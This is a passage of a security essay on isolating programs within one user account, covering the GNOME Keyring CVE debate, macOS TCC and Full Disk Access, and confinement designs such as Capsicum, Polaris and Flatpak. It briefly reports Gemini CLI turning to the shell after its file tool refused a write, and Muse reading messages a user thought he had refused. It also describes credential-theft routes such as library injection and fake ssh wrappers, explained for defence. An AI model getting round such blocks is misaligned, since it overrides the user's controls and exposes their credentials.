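Seong-Joong Kim reported this to Ubuntu in July 2018 in *Credentials located in gnome-keyring can be compromised easily*, with a demonstration program and a video. He wrote that the stored credentials were no safer than in a plain text file. He attributed the weakness to the lack of access control on D-Bus and proposed a policy file that would allow only named programs to call `GetSecret`. His draft mistakenly denied access to the network manager and GNOME's online accounts, although he had written in the comments that they would be allowed.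 Jamie Strandboge replied for Ubuntu that the behaviour was well known and intended. He said users who wanted a prompt could keep their more sensitive passwords in a separate keyring that did not unlock at login.

In November the report received the number CVE-2018-19358 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and Pardo (2018) entered it in Red Hat's bug tracker as *CVE-2018-19358 gnome-keyring*. Debarshi Ray rejected it the next day because he saw no difference between this and a command that copies the user's SSH keys to another machine. Riccardo Schirone objected that SSH keys should have a passphrase, which would make a stolen file useless. Ray replied that they don't always have one, that his photographs and bank statements were just as sensitive, and that any process could threaten to delete his home directory. He called the CVE "a joke" because people had understood these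 problems for years and no single patch would fix them.

Schirone still thought it was a security issue, but he accepted that the keyring was the wrong place to fix it. In December he closed the entry as "not a bug" and attributed the issue to the design of the Linux desktop. The severity scores also reflect this disagreement. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2018-19358*, the US government's vulnerability database rated the flaw 7.8 out of 10, while Red Hat rated it 5.5 because it counted a loss of confidentiality but no harm to the data's integrity or availability.

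Kim's remedy, a policy that admits Chrome and refuses the game, failed because it needs a reliable way to tell programs apart. *Re: gnome-keyring Passwords freely available after login*, a developer's reply to a December 2010 complaint, compares the keyring to a nightclub bouncer with a guest list and a queue of people who all have the same name. The keyring's developers had already tried identifying programs by file path. But all Python programs share the interpreter's path, and an attacker can start a trusted program in a way that makes it load the attacker's code. Kim noted that Apple had addressed a similar weakness in the macOS keychain with access controls. GNOME says the Linux desktop would first need several things, including application signing, which would give each program an identity that others cannot forge. Without such foundations, it regards protecting one of a user's applications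 from another as "security theater".

Kim was right about the exposure, and the maintainers were right that his policy file would not have stopped a competent attacker. But their argument differs from Schuh's. Ray's solution was to move applications into Flatpak, a sandboxing system for Linux. NIST's *CVE-2018-19358 Detail*, the official description of the flaw, records the vendor's defence that untrusted applications must not have access to the session bus at all. That defence assumes that somebody confines untrusted applications, and by default nobody confined Ana's game. Ubuntu's developers had seen this dependence years earlier. They had removed an older set of access lists from the keyring because every program ran in the same session anyway. They noted in *Application Confinement (Gnome-Keyring)*, a plan for the 2013 release, that this assumption would no longer hold once some applications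 ran in a sandbox.

### The argument on oss-security

In an October 2020 debate on oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security, Guninski (2020) asked in *major changes if gnu/linux dominates the desktop and/or mobile market?* whether Linux would need major security changes if it became the leading desktop system. The list's moderator, who writes as Solar Designer, answered that it would, because distributions do not isolate a user's applications from one another. He thought typical desktop users got most of their security from the web browser, which has its own sandbox.

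Schwartz, who worked on the Arch Linux distribution, expected no major change. A distribution's maintainers collect popular programs, vet them and publish packages that others can check against the source code. In his view, users trust a desktop program from such a source by installing and running it, and no further permission is needed. This is a good defence of the same-user rule for someone who installs only vetted packages. Schwartz recognised that it doesn't cover people who download random programs from GitHub or run what he called "`npm install theworld`", who are in the same position as a smartphone user whose app store relies on automated checks. Ana installs software this way every working day, and now her agent does too.

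McVittie, a Debian developer who maintains D-Bus, showed how the choice of boundary depends on the attacker. If a hostile user, Bob, attacks Alice, the system needs to identify which processes belong to Bob. If a compromised game attacks Alice's mail client and both run as Alice, user identifiers don't help.

In a later reply, Solar Designer called an everyday account equivalent to root if its owner ever uses `sudo` there, because her other programs can capture the password. He said the two differ "for safety, not security". This is a problem for defenders of the account boundary, who reject barriers inside the account because a hostile program can get around them. On a machine like Ana's, a hostile program can get around the barrier between her account and the system in much the same way. The separation between Ana's account and Ben's remains firm, but most laptops have no account for a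 second person.

### The argument from alternative routes

Chromium's list of what hostile software can do and Schuh's remarks about boundaries inside the account rest on a common argument. It has three premises:

1. A program running as Ana can change the behaviour of her other programs, by editing their settings or startup files, changing the search path or injecting code.
2. Some of her other programs must be able to read the key.
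3. A program that controls another program's behaviour can obtain whatever that program can read.

A hostile program that is stopped from opening the key can therefore still get it by other means. AppleInsider's *Google under fire for Chrome browser's password storage policy* quotes Schuh as saying that once an attacker reaches the account, "there are just too many vectors".

Restricting which programs can read a private key is not enough to protect it. If a Linux kernel let only ssh open Ana's key and changed nothing else, the game could not open the file itself. But it could start ssh with an environment variable set so that ssh loads a library the game has supplied. The kernel would let ssh open the key, and the library would copy the contents. If Ana blocked that method, the game could add a line to her shell's startup file so that the next time she typed `ssh`, she would run a wrapper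 that records her passphrase.

But confinement can make the argument's first premise false. If the game cannot write to Ana's startup files or settings, cannot start programs outside its sandbox, and cannot send requests to her other programs except through a service that checks them, then it has no alternative route of the kind Schuh had in mind. Browsers already confine the code in web pages this way. That code runs on the user's machine and in her session, but it cannot access her files. Microsoft's promise for AppContainer covers tampering as well as reading. The argument therefore rules out barriers that restrict only reading, but not those that also restrict writing and communication.

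It also assumes that the program is looking for a way around the restriction. An agent that opens `.ssh` by mistake while searching for a configuration file would most likely get "Permission denied" and carry on with its task, so a simple read barrier would have been all Ana needed. Agents do sometimes persist, as Gemini CLI's did when it turned to the shell after its file tool had refused a write. But a kernel rule would apply to both the file tool and the shell, and injecting a library into ssh is a much more elaborate step than trying the next obvious command.

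Even a weak barrier has some value against an attacker. An install script that runs for ten seconds can copy a readable key and exit. If it has to edit a startup file and wait for Ana to open a terminal, it needs more time and leaves a change that somebody may notice. Defenders of the user-account boundary reply that attackers automate such steps once and reuse them, and that users take more risks behind a barrier they believe in. The first claim is plausible, since injection tools are freely available. Schuh said that his team had years of data behind the second, but the press reports of the exchange do not include any. Microsoft has compromised by shipping weak barriers as defence in depth while declining to call them boundaries. This is honest towards researchers who read its criteria, but few of the people who see a User Account Control prompt will have read them.

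### The argument from free composition

The defenders' other argument grants that wide confinement could work as security and holds that it would ruin the computer. Its premises concern how people use their files:

1. A general-purpose computer is useful largely because any program can work on files that another program made, in combinations nobody planned.
2. A barrier between programs must either contain rules for the permitted combinations in advance or ask the user about each one.
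3. Nobody can write the rules in advance, and people who face frequent questions approve them without reading.

On this view, a barrier inside the user account will either block work the user wants or fail whenever it matters. In the oss-security exchange, Solar Designer, who favours isolation, conceded that Android users cannot even have a file manager that opens all other applications' files. Smoogen described how difficult it is to deal with someone who wants everything in containers for security and then wants a remote login into the container for debugging. He also expected many users to click "OK" blindly.

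Zimmerman argued from his own experience. He moves text between the two X Window clipboards through a scratch page in his text editor, and he can drag objects on the screen only with the keypad. Accessibility software doesn't help him because he fits none of the categories it provides for. He can use his desktop because X Window, despite its security flaws, lets programs interact in ways its designers did not foresee, and he asked which of its replacements could do the same.

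McVittie's account of Flatpak weakens the second premise. When Ana picks a document in an application's "Open" dialog, her choice can itself grant access to that document, without anyone writing a rule or asking her an extra question, if the dialog belongs to the desktop and not to the application. In another message, though, McVittie says the boundary is quite strong for programs that open files through the standard dialogs but "extremely leaky" for older programs that expect to find everything in place. Schwartz had likewise observed that sandboxed programs often end up with access to the whole file system for the sake of convenience.

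The argument is also much weaker for credentials than for documents. Ana wants her editor, compiler, search tool and backup program to read the same source files, and she may add a new tool tomorrow. Very few programs need to read her private key, `id_ed25519`. Most of those that use it, such as git, can do so through ssh without opening the file. Free composition may justify letting the game read her holiday photographs, but it hardly justifies giving the game access to her key. Ray would answer that the photographs matter too, and that a system protecting only keys leaves the user exposed to blackmail over everything else. That is true, but copying the photographs does not let a thief log in to her employer's servers.

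Defenders make two further arguments. The first is that sandboxing can weaken the boundary that does hold, the one between users. McVittie points out that the kernel features used to separate a user's applications have exposed flaws through which one user could attack another. The second is that sandboxing doesn't suit the programs at issue here. McVittie had spent much of the exchange explaining how Flatpak isolates applications, but in his last message he named file managers, development tools and system administration tools as programs for which a meaningful sandbox "would defeat the purpose". He counted them as part of the desktop that the user has to trust. About two weeks earlier, Ellerman had recommended `firejail`, a small program that runs a command in a sandbox, as a way to isolate a build environment from the rest of the home directory.

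## The case for guarding selected data on macOS

macOS has a barrier inside the user account, although it does not put every program in a sandbox. Programs run as the user and open most files by the ordinary Unix rule. But an application needs the user's consent before it can read certain data, such as mail, messages and the contents of the Documents folder. The argument for this arrangement is that people want their programs to share files, but do not expect a game to read their messages. If the system asks only where a program's access would surprise its user, existing programs can carry on largely unchanged and people have fewer questions to answer.

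macOS prompts the user through a service called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which, unlike the GNOME Keyring, can reliably tell one of Ana's programs from another. Mac developers normally sign their applications with certificates from Apple, so macOS can recognise an application even though it has the same UID as everything else. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) describes two grounds for allowing access: consent, which the user gives by answering a dialog, and intent, which she shows by an action such as choosing a file in an Open panel.

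### How the protected data grew

SentinelOne, a security company that studied TCC's weaknesses in 2021, dates the first controls to OS X Mountain Lion in 2012, which required applications to ask before reading the user's contacts. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC*, TCC took its current form in macOS 10.14 Mojave in 2018 and has grown with every major version since. Mojave used TCC to protect the data stored by Mail, Messages and Safari.

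Since the next version, macOS 10.15 (Catalina, 2019), applications have also needed consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. The same document describes Full Disk Access, which bypasses all these consent prompts. The user must add an application to a list in the system settings, and TCC then lets it read nearly everything. Apple dates this requirement to macOS 10.13, a year before Mojave. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, points out that an application cannot give itself Full Disk Access through its code or through an entitlement (a permission written into its signature).

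Apple then protected the data that applications keep for themselves. A sandboxed Mac application stores its files in its own directory, called a container. Starting with macOS Sonoma in 2023, the system asked for permission before one application read another's container. The permission lasted until the application closed, according to *What's new in privacy* on WWDC Notes, a collection of notes on Apple's developer sessions. Applications from the same developer or with Full Disk Access needed no permission. Apple's 2024 session, also titled *What's new in privacy*, has a chapter on similar protection for containers shared by several applications from one developer.

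As of macOS Tahoe 26.4, the protected locations in general use were Desktop, Documents, Downloads, iCloud Drive, other companies' cloud storage, removable and network volumes, and Time Machine backups. This list comes from *Privacy: protected folders* by The Eclectic Light Company, which could find no complete and current official list.

macOS 27, called Golden Gate, went further and stopped asking about containers. Crosley, in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, reports that the system now refuses by default when an application tries to read another developer's container, and that the user can change this only in the settings. The refusal comes when the program opens the file, so to the program it can look as if the file is missing.

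The same version began to guard the data of some applications that have no sandbox. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a researcher who could not open Firefox's profile folder from Terminal but could open the folder of MacPass, a password manager. He traced the difference to a list of chosen applications inside a system service. A browser profile contains saved logins, so Apple does guard a store of credentials here. One reader raised a small-scale version of the argument from free composition, objecting that the Firefox folder includes files people are supposed to edit by hand and that he could see no way to opt out.

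### One request from Terminal

Suppose Ana works on a Mac and types `cat ~/Documents/notes.txt` in Terminal. She owns the file, so the ordinary permission check would let cat read it. TCC can only restrict access further, and it never opens a file that the permissions close. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy: Files & Folders or Full Disk Access?* followed such requests through the system log, using a small test application called Insent. For Ana's command the steps are these:

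1. macOS passes the request to `sandboxd`, the service that enforces sandbox rules. It does this for protected folders even when the program does not run in a sandbox of its own.
2. `sandboxd` asks TCC whether the requester has Full Disk Access. To answer, TCC needs to know which application the request belongs to, so it follows the chain of processes upwards from cat. The chain ends at Terminal, which is the responsible process.
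3. If Terminal has Full Disk Access, TCC approves the request and cat reads the file.
4. If not, TCC looks up whether Terminal has permission for the Documents folder, and checks the signature of the program. A recorded "yes" lets cat read the file. A recorded "no" makes the request fail without a dialog.
5. If TCC has no record, macOS shows Ana a dialog that names Terminal, and acts on her answer.

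In the log, TCC's decision came about 60 milliseconds after the click in Insent, whether Insent already had permission or its permission was switched off. Insent was responsible for itself because it is an ordinary application. A command needs the longer chain because it has no window of its own for requesting permission.

When Ana turns off Full Disk Access for an app, she only removes an exemption, and TCC then checks the app's folder permission. Turning off the folder permission blocks the app from that folder unless it has Full Disk Access.

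Now suppose Ana types `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` in the same window.

| Terminal's permissions | Reading `~/Documents/notes.txt` | Reading `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing recorded | macOS asks Ana | succeeds |
| Documents allowed | succeeds | succeeds |
| Documents refused | fails | succeeds |
| Full Disk Access | succeeds | succeeds |

The last column never changes because `.ssh` is not a protected folder, so access depends on the UID and the permission bits. Neither Apple's guide nor The Eclectic Light Company's list includes it. Without an official list, a little doubt remains, but ssh routinely reads keys from that directory without any dialog, which also suggests that it is unprotected. Oddly, if Ana backs up her Mac with Time Machine, TCC protects the copy of the key in the backup but not the original.

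TCC's folder rules also apply only to reading. The Eclectic Light Company found that Insent could write test files into protected folders wherever the logged-in user had ordinary permission to write. The company's explainer says that saving a file needs consent too, but the test is better evidence. The shell's startup file is not in a protected folder. A program that TCC stops from reading Documents can therefore add a line to that file, and the line will run with Terminal's permissions the next time Ana opens Terminal.

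### An agent in a terminal with Full Disk Access

Many developers give Terminal Full Disk Access, for example to make a backup script work or to stop the dialogs. Everything they run in it then has the same access, though the settings list only Terminal. If Ana does this and starts her coding agent there, macOS traces the agent back to Terminal, along with the shell, npm, the test runner and every library the tests load. All of them can read her mail, messages and browsing history without a dialog, as well as her backups, which may still contain a credential file she deleted last spring.

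The Eclectic Light Company warns about giving Terminal Full Disk Access, because one flawed or malicious tool in the shell can then access the whole disk. Attackers already trick people into pasting commands into Terminal. The company advises against leaving the permission on for longer than necessary. A background service that needs the permission, such as a backup job, can have its own entry in the Full Disk Access list, so it doesn't have to use Terminal's.

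A narrower permission has the same weakness. Suppose Ana keeps her project in Documents and clicks "Allow" when she first lists the folder in a terminal. She means to approve only her own command, but a month later an install script run in the same terminal can read the tax return next to her project without another prompt.

Other development programs work the same way. Tsai's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process* quotes a developer who found that Qt Creator, a programming environment, had become responsible for every application he ran or debugged from it. When one of those applications needed a permission, macOS looked in Qt Creator for the text explaining why. A reader commented that he had given every permission to both Qt Creator and his terminal program.

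A program can disclaim responsibility for a process it starts, so that the new process must request access in its own name. The debugger LLDB does this, but Apple has not documented the function. A terminal could in principle use it when starting coding agents, and Ana could then deny her agent access that she allows Terminal. But the agent would still be responsible for the test runner and the install scripts of the packages it fetched.

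### Keychain access lists

The keychain is macOS's store for passwords, tokens and keys. Each item in Ana's login keychain has a list of applications that may read it without asking her, normally including the one that saved it. macOS checks applications against the list by signature, so an update from the same developer still matches but a fake application with the same name does not. When any other application requests the item, macOS shows a dialog in which Ana can refuse, allow the request once, or add the application to the list permanently. The game's request for her bank password would bring up this dialog on a Mac, whereas the GNOME Keyring would grant it silently.

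Command-line tools fit this scheme poorly. Many of them are scripts, and macOS checks the signature of the interpreter, such as Node or Python, rather than the script. If Ana always allows Node to read a token, every JavaScript program she runs with Node can read it, including the install script. Tools that people compile themselves often have no developer certificate. macOS can identify such a tool only by a hash of its contents, so Ana has to answer the prompt again for each new build.

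Some tools avoid these dialogs by calling a helper, such as Apple's `security` command or the keychain helper that comes with Git. The helper is on the item's access list, and it reads and prints the secret without checking which program called it. Any of Ana's programs can therefore run the helper and collect the output. macOS has a newer kind of keychain that uses entitlements instead of access lists. Entitlements require a profile from Apple inside an application package, and a bare command-line program has no package to hold the profile.

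Access lists therefore work best for an ordinary signed application that reads its own secrets, and worst for the tools that use most of a developer's credentials. They don't protect a private key in `~/.ssh` at all, because that file is outside the keychain.

### The limits SentinelOne described

SentinelOne argued in 2021 that TCC worked as intended only when users and applications behaved as Apple expected. In its main examples, access spreads further than the person who granted it would guess.

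Permission for a folder applies to one user's account, but Full Disk Access applies to the whole machine. If Ana, an administrator, gives it to Terminal for her own convenience, Ben's Terminal has it too. SentinelOne reported that even a user without administrator rights could then read everyone's files through a snapshot of the disk, and that Apple appeared to regard this as intended behaviour.

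The second example is automation, a separate permission that lets one application give instructions to another. The Finder, the Mac's file manager, always has Full Disk Access and does not appear in the list. An application with permission to automate the Finder could have it copy a protected file to an unprotected place, then read the copy. The application did not need Full Disk Access itself, and the user only had to approve a request that sounded much less serious. Automating the Finder has many legitimate uses, and the permission could not allow them without also allowing this one.

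SentinelOne also counted several known ways to bypass TCC, at least one of which attackers had used. Apple could fix those bugs one by one, but the spread of Full Disk Access and the Finder's role came from the design.

Apple has since closed some of the gaps. The container protections of 2023 and later put much application data out of reach of ordinary programs. In macOS 27, Apple also moved the database in which TCC records a user's decisions, so that an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer edit it. Readers of Tsai found that they could still write to it after switching off System Integrity Protection, which protects system files even from root, but few people do that. The move also broke a common test for Full Disk Access, in which an application tried to open the database. *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, a question on Apple's developer forum, reports that the test now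 fails even for applications that have the permission. Apple's announcements don't make clear whether an application can still use the Finder's access.

### Apple's statement of 2 October 2026

Desktop agents made Full Disk Access a more pressing issue. OpenClaw, Dots and Meta's Muse often encourage users to grant it so that the agent can do more kinds of work, according to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*. In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had read his messages although he thought he had refused permission. Meta replied that Muse can read messages only if the user has enabled both Full Disk Access and a Messages option in Muse.

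On 2 October Apple told developers that it would add controls to Full Disk Access. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reproduces the statement, which does not mention Muse. Apple said the permission was meant to let backup software work, but that some developers were using it to expose files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. Granting it would in future take "very explicit user action". Apple expected the risk to grow substantially as agents became more capable and autonomous.

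Heer found the facts of the Muse case confusing, and so did Jeff Johnson, a developer who tried to reproduce it and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. On either account, the permission was coarse. Once Muse had it, the only control on the agent's access to the messages was a switch in Muse's own settings, which macOS did not enforce.

Heer also had two objections to Apple's plan. He did not want disk utilities, design software and Terminal to lose Full Disk Access, which people give to them as well as to backup programs. He also worried that Apple's own assistant, Siri, would not have to ask for permission as rival agents did. In Golden Gate, Siri can reach an application unless the user excludes it.

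### What changes in macOS 27.3

Some applications that ask for Full Disk Access can now get a limited set of protected folders instead. Apple announced the details on 16 November, with the second beta of macOS 27.3, and explains them to users in *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*. Tsai (2026) describes the new procedure in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*. The default button is "Choose Folders". A user who wants to grant everything must click "Bypass System Protections", approve each type of exposed data with a red "OK" button, turn on the permission and enter a password. In *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, Heer (2026) counted three such buttons and thought the screen made applications look like malware, but on balance called the folder option an improvement.

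The other change concerns control of applications. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* explains that in macOS 27.2, the Device Control and Data Access setting let a program read and send email, watch the keyboard, record the screen and operate other applications. Version 27.3 splits this setting in two. Accessibility is for assistive technologies such as screen readers. System & App Protection Override is for automation and lets the user choose which applications a program may control, so an agent could work with Mail but not Messages. For each application, the user can always allow control or have macOS ask every time, according to Mynavi News' *Apple、フルディスクアクセスなどMacの権限設定を細分化 AIエージェント普及で* (2026).

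An indicator appears while one application controls another under this permission. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* reports that some early testers disliked the indicator because they could not dismiss it, even for window managers they had approved long ago.

Apple exempts disk-backup software and assistive technology. Their developers can apply for entitlements that preserve the old procedure for new installations, and the applications Apple already knows about keep it without an entitlement. The new procedure applies only to new requests. Permissions that users granted earlier remain in effect, so a terminal that had Full Disk Access in October still has it after the update.

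The new version was still in beta on 1 December, when MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) reported the third public beta. According to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*, the final release was expected later that month. The third beta made the procedure slightly easier, because the "+" button in the settings lists applications that recently asked for the permission. It also removed some switches that testers had used to turn off parts of the new protection.

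Tsai, who develops Mac software, thinks applications should be able to tell macOS which folders they need and find out which ones the user chose. They currently can't do either, so developers have to write instructions and hope that people follow them. He would also like a read-only option. He reports that TCC itself often goes wrong. Customers add his application to the list and it doesn't appear, and in the worst cases they have to reinstall macOS. These faults matter because a system of consent depends on the computer recording the user's answer correctly.

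### Keys in a developer's home directory

None of these changes protects Ana's private key. Suppose she installs a desktop agent under macOS 27.3 and, when it asks for Full Disk Access, gives it only her Documents folder. According to Apple's support page, "system protections stay in place for the rest of your data". That is true of her mail, but TCC never protected `~/.ssh`, so the agent can still read the key. It can also read environment variables and tokens in other hidden files under her home directory. Much of what the malicious Nx package looked for is usually kept in such places.

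Apple could add `.ssh` to the protected folders. The Firefox case suggests that macOS already has the mechanism for this, and the protection would work fairly well against the game. A game that Ana starts from the desktop is its own responsible process, so the dialog would name the game, and she would have good reason to refuse.

The install script is harder to stop, because it runs under the same terminal as ssh and git. If Ana refused Terminal access to the directory, ssh could no longer read her key when she pushed her code. If she allowed it, the script would have access too. macOS would have to check which program is opening the file and let only ssh read the key. This rule would be stronger on a Mac than on the Linux desktop, because macOS ignores attempts to load a foreign library into Apple's own programs. But TCC would still let the script edit her shell's startup file to plant a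 fake `ssh`.

For a developer today, TCC can limit the rest of the damage. Many services send password resets by email and login codes by text message, so a thief who can read Ana's mail and messages may get into accounts whose passwords were never on her disk. As long as her terminal lacks Full Disk Access, a hijacked agent or a malicious package has to get past a dialog to reach her mail and messages. She therefore has good reason to review the permissions listed in her settings, because macOS 27.3 will not withdraw any she granted before.

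## The case for confining every application

TCC protects the data on Apple's list, which doesn't include Ana's SSH key. Advocates of confinement think a program should start with access to its own files and almost nothing else, and should gain access to each further file through something the user does anyway, such as choosing it in an "Open" dialog. Nobody would then have to decide in advance which data needs protection. The game couldn't read Ana's key, tax return or shopping list unless she gave it that file.

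The case for confining every application assumes that most programs need only a few of the user's files at a time, and that the user already shows which ones by double-clicking, dragging or choosing them. If both assumptions hold, the system can treat that act as permission instead of asking separately. Anderson (2017) writes in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* that users often need finer control than Unix has offered, for example to share a single contact or to let someone manage a single calendar.

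### Passing an open file instead of its name

The idea comes from research on capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and carry the right to use it. Hardy wanted his compiler to use them. Suppose Ana wants a converter to turn `report.odt` into a PDF. With capabilities, her shell passes the converter an open descriptor instead of the file's name, and the converter has no reference to anything else. A caller cannot pass a valid descriptor unless it had permission to open the file (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2014).

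Access lists and capabilities can both be described by a table with a row for each program and a column for each file, where each cell records what the program may do to the file. An access list is one column, stored with the file, and a list of capabilities is one row, stored with the program. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two behave differently once programs start running. An access list has to name whoever it admits, and somebody has to keep the names up to date. Processes start and end all the time, so designers chose names that rarely change, usually those of user accounts. A capability system doesn't need the names, because holding a reference to a file gives a program access to it. Two copies of the converter can therefore run side by side, each with a different report and no access to the other's.

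Miller and colleagues argue that a capability can be revoked after a program has received it, contrary to a common objection. Alice can give Bob a reference to a forwarder that she controls, which passes his requests on to the real object. When she tells the forwarder to stop, Bob still has his reference but can no longer use it to reach the object.

On ordinary Unix, passing a descriptor does not confine the program that receives it, because the program can still open other files by their paths. *A Taste of Capsicum* describes an extension to FreeBSD, an operating system similar to Linux, that can remove this ability. When a process calls the function `cap_enter()`, the kernel stops accepting absolute file paths from it, along with other system-wide names such as process numbers. From then on, the process can use only what it holds or what another process passes to it. It can't undo the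 call, and its child processes inherit the restriction. Capsicum also lets a program limit what a descriptor allows before passing it on, because on ordinary Unix even a descriptor opened only for reading lets its holder change the file's permission bits.

The programming effort varied considerably. Sandboxing tcpdump, a network tool with a long history of security flaws, took about ten lines of code, and the Chromium browser took about a hundred. The compression program gzip needed 409, because its developers had to split it into a part that opens files and a part that does the risky decoding. Even tcpdump had an unexpected problem, because it looked up network names only after entering the restricted mode, when it could no longer open the files the lookup needed.

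Capsicum suits an honest author who wants to limit the damage from a bug, but the author of a malicious game would leave out the call. To confine a program like that, whoever starts it has to impose the limits. On a desktop, the system then needs a way to learn which files the user wants the program to have.

### Learning the user's wishes from what she does

In 2000, Balfanz and Simon's *WindowBox* proposed a deliberately crude way to separate applications. They thought ordinary users would never manage access lists well, but that anyone could understand two unconnected computers, where files move only if somebody carries them across on a floppy disk. Their prototype, a modified Windows 2000, reproduced this arrangement on one machine by having the user switch between several desktops, perhaps one for work, one for personal finance and one for games.

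Inside Windows, each desktop was a user group with its own SID. A program started on a desktop got a token with that desktop's SID, but no other desktop's SID and no administrator rights. The kernel labelled every new file with the desktop of the program that created it. Before the normal access check, it refused access to a labelled file unless the process's token contained the same desktop's SID. Only one privileged program could move a file between desktops, and it asked the user first. Each desktop could also have its own list of permitted network addresses.

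If Ana had used WindowBox, a game on her play desktop could not have read a key on her work desktop. Balfanz and Simon supported their design with examples of this kind, including the Melissa email worm, rather than user trials. They acknowledged that information could still leak between desktops, for instance through unlabeled files. A larger limitation for a developer is that programs on the same desktop are no better protected from one another than before. Ana's install script would run on her work desktop, where it could still read her key.

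Stiegler, Karp and colleagues (2006), in *Polaris*, confined single applications, on an unmodified copy of Windows XP. Their system, from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, ran each protected application in a restricted user account of its own. When Ana double-clicked a spreadsheet, it did the following:

1. It copied the spreadsheet to a folder that Excel's restricted account could use.
2. It started a synchroniser, which kept the copy and the original the same.
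3. It launched Excel in the restricted account, where Excel could reach its own program files and the copy, but none of Ana's other documents.

If Ana then chose File > Open, Polaris detected the dialog and replaced it with one belonging to a separate process, the Powerbox, which had access to all her files. She picked a file as usual, and Polaris gave Excel a copy. Ana never saw a security question. The developers preferred copying to changing the original's access list because programs such as Word create temporary files beside the document. To edit the original, Word would have needed permission to write in the whole folder.

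About 25 people at Hewlett-Packard, and some outside it, used the first version of Polaris from June 2005. According to the developers, one executive worked with it for several days before anyone told him it was there, and several users escaped harm when viruses ran inside protected applications. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since most of the testers were colleagues and there was no comparison group. The developers also reported that many games and the encryption program PGP didn't work. Polaris did not restrict the network, so a virus could still send out the document the user had open. It also had trouble with spreadsheets that refer to other spreadsheets, because the user had chosen only the first one. Compilers have the same problem on a far larger scale.

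Android applies the same technique as Polaris to every application. It gives each one a separate Unix user ID, so the kernel check that keeps Ben out of Ana's files also keeps one application out of another's. Once every application is isolated, users need a way to share things between them. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed extending the principle of the file dialog to cameras, location, the clipboard and other resources. An application would leave a space in its window where the system would draw a button, such as a picture of a camera. The user would grant permission by clicking the button. For a single photograph, the system would take the picture itself and pass it to the application, so the application would never control the camera.

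A malicious application might try to steal such a click, so the kernel prevented applications from drawing on the button or faking a click. It also kept the button inactive until the button had been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds. Roesner and colleagues built this design into a research operating system and tested it in several ways.

- They collected 631 known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox and picked out those that concerned access to the user's data and devices. By their own assessment, the design would have ruled out 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox.
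- They examined 100 popular Android applications. In 91 of them, every legitimate use of a protected resource followed directly from something the user did. Only five needed permanent access once the researchers had allowed for scheduled tasks and other workarounds.
- They surveyed 139 people about the clipboard. Over 40%, more than gave any other answer, wrongly believed that an application could read the clipboard only when the user pasted.

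For phone applications at least, the results support the second claim behind confinement, that users' ordinary actions reveal what they want to share. They are weaker evidence for desktops, where a backup program or search tool reads thousands of files that nobody clicked. The researchers admitted that a cleverly designed application could still mislead people, for example by using location buttons as the circles in a game of noughts and crosses. In 2016, *Overhaul*, by Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, brought a related scheme to traditional operating systems, again using the user's input to decide when a program may have access.

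### How Flatpak hands over one file

Flatpak applies these ideas on ordinary Linux desktops. By default, it runs an application in a container with almost no access to the underlying system or the internet, according to LWN, a Linux news site. Whoever packages the application can request more access in a file called the manifest. Suppose Ana installs a drawing program from Flathub, the main store for Flatpak, and the program's manifest requests no access to her files.

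On Linux, a process's mount namespace determines which directories it sees at which paths. Most of Ana's programs share one namespace. Flatpak creates a new one for each application it starts and puts only selected directories in it (Dunlap, Enck and Reaves, 2022, *A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux*). The drawing program sees its own files, the libraries it needs and a home directory that contains little besides the program's data.

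Suppose the program tries to open `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`. It still runs with UID 1000, and the key still has mode 0600, so the permission bits would allow access. But the kernel looks up each directory in the path before it checks the key's permission bits, and `.ssh` does not exist in the program's view of the filesystem. The call fails with "No such file or directory".

The sandbox also blocks most of the indirect routes. `/proc` shows only processes inside the sandbox, so the program can't collect environment variables from Ana's terminal. A filter on system calls stops it from attaching to other programs as a debugger. The program can't add a line to her shell's startup file, because the sandbox hides that file too. Flatpak filters the program's messages on the session bus, and the program can't reach ssh-agent unless its manifest requests the agent's socket. Schuh's argument relied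 on routes like these.

The program still has to open Ana's drawings, and for this it uses a portal, a service outside the sandbox that is safe to expose to untrusted applications. The procedure, as GNOME's *Flatpak* (2018) describes it, works like this:

1. Ana clicks "Open". The drawing program sends a request over the session bus to the file-chooser portal.
2. The portal shows a file dialog. This dialog runs outside the sandbox with Ana's ordinary access, so she can browse all her folders. The drawing program can't see what it contains.
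3. Ana chooses `map.svg`. Another service, the document portal, records that this application may use this file.
4. The document portal makes the file available under `/run/user/1000/doc`, in a directory with an identifier for that document. Each application has its own view of this place, and Flatpak shows the drawing program only its own.
5. The program receives the new path and opens the file in the normal way. If Ana cancels, it receives nothing.

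The program gets a path rather than a file descriptor, but the path leads to only one file and exists only in that program's view, so it serves as a capability. The document portal stands between the program and the original file, like the forwarder that Alice gave Bob. Ana can list the files each application has received with `flatpak document-list` and withdraw one with `flatpak document-unexport`.

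GNOME's developers chose this design because people dismiss direct questions about permissions without much thought. In a file dialog, the user picks the drawing she wants to open, which she would have done anyway. With a TCC prompt, she has to stop and decide whether the program may read a whole folder.

### How broad permissions restore the old model

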